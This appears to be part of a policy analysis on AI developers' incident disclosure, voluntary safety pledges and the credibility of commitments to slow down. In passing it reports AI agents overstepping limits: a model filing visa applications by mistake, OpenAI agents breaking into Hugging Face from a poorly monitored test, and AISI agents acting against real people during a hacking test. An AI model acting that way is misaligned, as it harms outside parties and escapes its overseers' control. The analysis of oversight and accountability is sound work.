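Seven reports in nearly 10,000 is very few, but that does not prove concealment. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, many may have had no serious incident, and an annual report has to cover only what would matter to an investor. The same limit would apply to Anthropic. The 20 visa applications its model filed by mistake probably cost the company too little to require a mention, even though they revealed a tendency that safety researchers would want to know about.

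### How a post-mortem becomes evidence

Hoefer points out that a candid post-mortem can help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair as proof of negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. But many courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair. A company can therefore install a missing safeguard with little legal risk, but takes a larger risk by writing down why it was missing.

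Companies try to keep incident reports confidential by having their lawyers commission them, but this does not always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a large data breach, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports or to write no report at all. This advice is especially damaging to a root-cause analysis, because engineers need the recommendations most.

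California sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its 37-page account of the Hugging Face break-in. Staying silent would not have protected OpenAI from that suit, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI. Lawyers at other developers may still conclude that publishing was a mistake.

Hiding incidents also carries legal risk. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the company by hiding a data breach. The commission has now subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, so deliberately hiding a relevant incident from it could be riskier for them than disclosing one. A safe harbor would give developers more reason to disclose incidents, especially those that nobody is investigating yet.

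### The pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

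Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on public evidence that they had kept them. The average score was a little over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

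Wang and colleagues measured what companies had disclosed about their practices, not whether the practices worked. A company that scored zero for protecting its weights may have had good security and published nothing about it. A high score is not proof of safe practice either. OpenAI came first, and about a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face from a test that the company was barely monitoring.

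The pledges also lacked deadlines. Google and OpenAI had both promised to share information about AI risks, but without a deadline it is hard to say that either broke its promise by sharing some of it weeks late in 2026. California has since made part of the pledges enforceable by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, like the 2023 pledges, and five of its six signatories had also made those pledges (xAI had not). The accord improves on them in at least one respect, because the companies have agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and anyone can check whether they have.

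### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, it would pause training until the measures caught up, whatever other companies did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It replaced the promise with plans to publish its safety goals and regular reports on risk.

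The argument is reasonable on its own terms, since a careful company that falls behind loses influence over the technology, and admitting that it would not pause alone is more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only useful when a company would prefer to continue. If competition justifies withdrawing the promise, outsiders should not have relied on it. A November 2026 statement coordinated by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organizers cited the decision to withdraw the promise.

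### Does anyone force a company to ship?

In their open letter, lab employees said competition keeps companies from slowing down alone. According to Dina, Huang answered that nobody is pushing them to ship. Both can be right, because a company can be free to wait and still lose by waiting. Suppose that delaying a release to fix a safety problem would save a developer $100 million in expected lawsuits and repairs. If its competitors also wait, it loses $60 million in sales, for a net gain of $40 million. If they don't, it loses $300 million in sales as customers switch to them, for a net loss of $200 million. The developer will probably ship, although nobody is forcing it to. Even if its competitors promised to wait, it might still ship, since each company could gain customers by breaking the promise first.

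Liability could change the result, as Huang hopes, if courts made the safety problem expensive enough. In this example, the expected legal and repair costs would have to triple before a developer could delay alone without losing money.

The evidence is mixed. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI executives told two employees that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates, which supports the letter. OpenAI's decision in October to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed its safety tests supports Huang. The employees' testimony is also somewhat credible because many of them own shares in their companies and stand to lose money from a slowdown.

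### Anthropic delays a training run

By September, the CEOs of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for AI development to slow down. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) also reported that OpenAI would delay its public share offering. Both companies said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety.

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

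This is the best evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, its competitors had not agreed to wait, and no remaining promise required it to stop.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and other developers can carry on at full speed. The estimate excludes the pause on releases and any benefit from Anthropic using the time to secure its systems. Still, it supports the reasoning behind Anthropic's decision in February, since one company acting alone seems to delay dangerous capabilities very little.

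### Telling a durable commitment from an untested one

A company that keeps a promise when it has nothing to lose reveals little about what it will do when it has a lot to lose. Suppose half of all developers are reliable, keeping 95 percent of easy promises and 90 percent of hard ones, while the other half keep 90 percent of easy promises but only 20 percent of hard ones. An observer who sees a developer keep five easy promises should raise their confidence that it is reliable from 50 percent to only 57 percent. Seeing it keep one hard promise instead would raise that confidence from 50 percent to 82 percent.

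Hiring an auditor by December 31 costs little for a company of Google's size. OpenAI's pauses cost more, but they followed serious incidents, when continuing would have been hard to defend. Anthropic's delay was expensive and voluntary, but it did not fulfill an earlier promise. It shows that Amodei was willing to wait in November 2026, but it does not commit the company to waiting next time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has given an example of a checkable commitment. In August, its *Incident Report* disclosed that its agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations during a hacking test. AISI paused its riskiest tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. On October 1, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating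 dangerous capabilities* (2026) described how the institute had met each condition and said that most testing could resume. AISI judged its own compliance and has no competitors, so its example shows how to word a commitment but not whether a company would keep one.

Developers rarely word their safety claims precisely enough to be tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is premature to talk about verifying companies' commitments to slow down, because the companies do not yet make structured claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. For example, unless Anthropic states how well its misuse filters must perform before it ends its release pause, outsiders can't tell whether it ends the pause because the filters are good enough or because a competitor is gaining customers.

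Outside evaluators working within the companies could help answer such questions. Leading developers promised in September to give them access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo, which evaluates AI models itself, cautions that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

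It would be most informative to see a developer publish a condition in advance, learn from an outside evaluator that it has not met the condition, and keep waiting after a competitor releases a better model. No developer has publicly done this. Anthropic could come close in January if it first published what its security and alignment work must achieve before training begins. If the work then ran late, outsiders could see whether the company kept to its condition or its schedule.
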